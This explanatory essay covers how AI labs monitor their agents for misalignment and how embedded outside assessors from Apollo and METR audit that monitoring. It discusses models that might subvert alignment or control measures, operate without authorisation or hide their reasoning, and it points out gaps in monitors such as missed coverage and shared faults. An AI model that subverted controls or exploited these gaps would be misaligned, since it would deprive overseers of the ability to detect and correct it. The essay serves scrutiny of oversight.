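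OpenAI already monitors its own agents with several layers, mainly to detect misconduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, in order: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. This saves a great deal of human effort, but the people who respond at the end depend on those layers to bring them the right cases. OpenAI therefore also audits current traffic and has testers attack the system.

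### Who checks the AI overseers?

The company that builds an AI overseer usually also decides whether it is good enough. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Testing the model alone also does not show whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or how staff respond to an alarm.

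In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. The assessors mainly audit and do not approve individual actions.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, break the question of whether a company's monitoring works into six claims that assessors could try to verify or disprove. Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive. Three of the six cover the matters on which the evidence about AI overseers is weakest:

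- Coverage: monitors watch every setting in which the company uses its models internally. Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents failed on this point when it overlooked a whole set of transcripts.
- Capability: if a model started operating inside the company without authorisation, the monitors would detect it. An assessor would have to choose the test attacks carefully, since UK AISI found that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how testers generate them.
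- Trust: the company can trust the monitors themselves. This is hard to establish because developers often build them from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the models they watch.

The framework also covers whether the company would properly disclose an incident. It deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other measures that block actions, so a company could satisfy all six claims and still have no fixed limit on what a misbehaving agent can do before someone responds. Assessors who want to know how much damage is possible would have to test any limits separately.

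Apollo Research is trying out this kind of assessment at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

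At Anthropic, the assessors come from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment in the company's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help competitors or malicious users. Outsiders can instead examine that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

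METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. It added that much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. This makes the removal more serious, because other experts cannot check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

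Some critics doubt that assessors in this position can restrain a company at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

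Apollo Research also has a conflict of interest, because it sells Watcher, a product for monitoring AI agents, and may benefit commercially when companies worry about monitoring. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

These objections count strongly against treating the assessors as a regulator, but less against the claim that they make it harder for a company to deceive itself or the public. Before they had this level of access, METR's staff had already found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring and judged Anthropic's evidence about its models inadequate. The assessors cannot yet make a company act on such findings. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept using a monitor that an assessor had shown to be unreliable, the assessor's main remedy would be to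 publish that finding, in whatever detail the company allowed.
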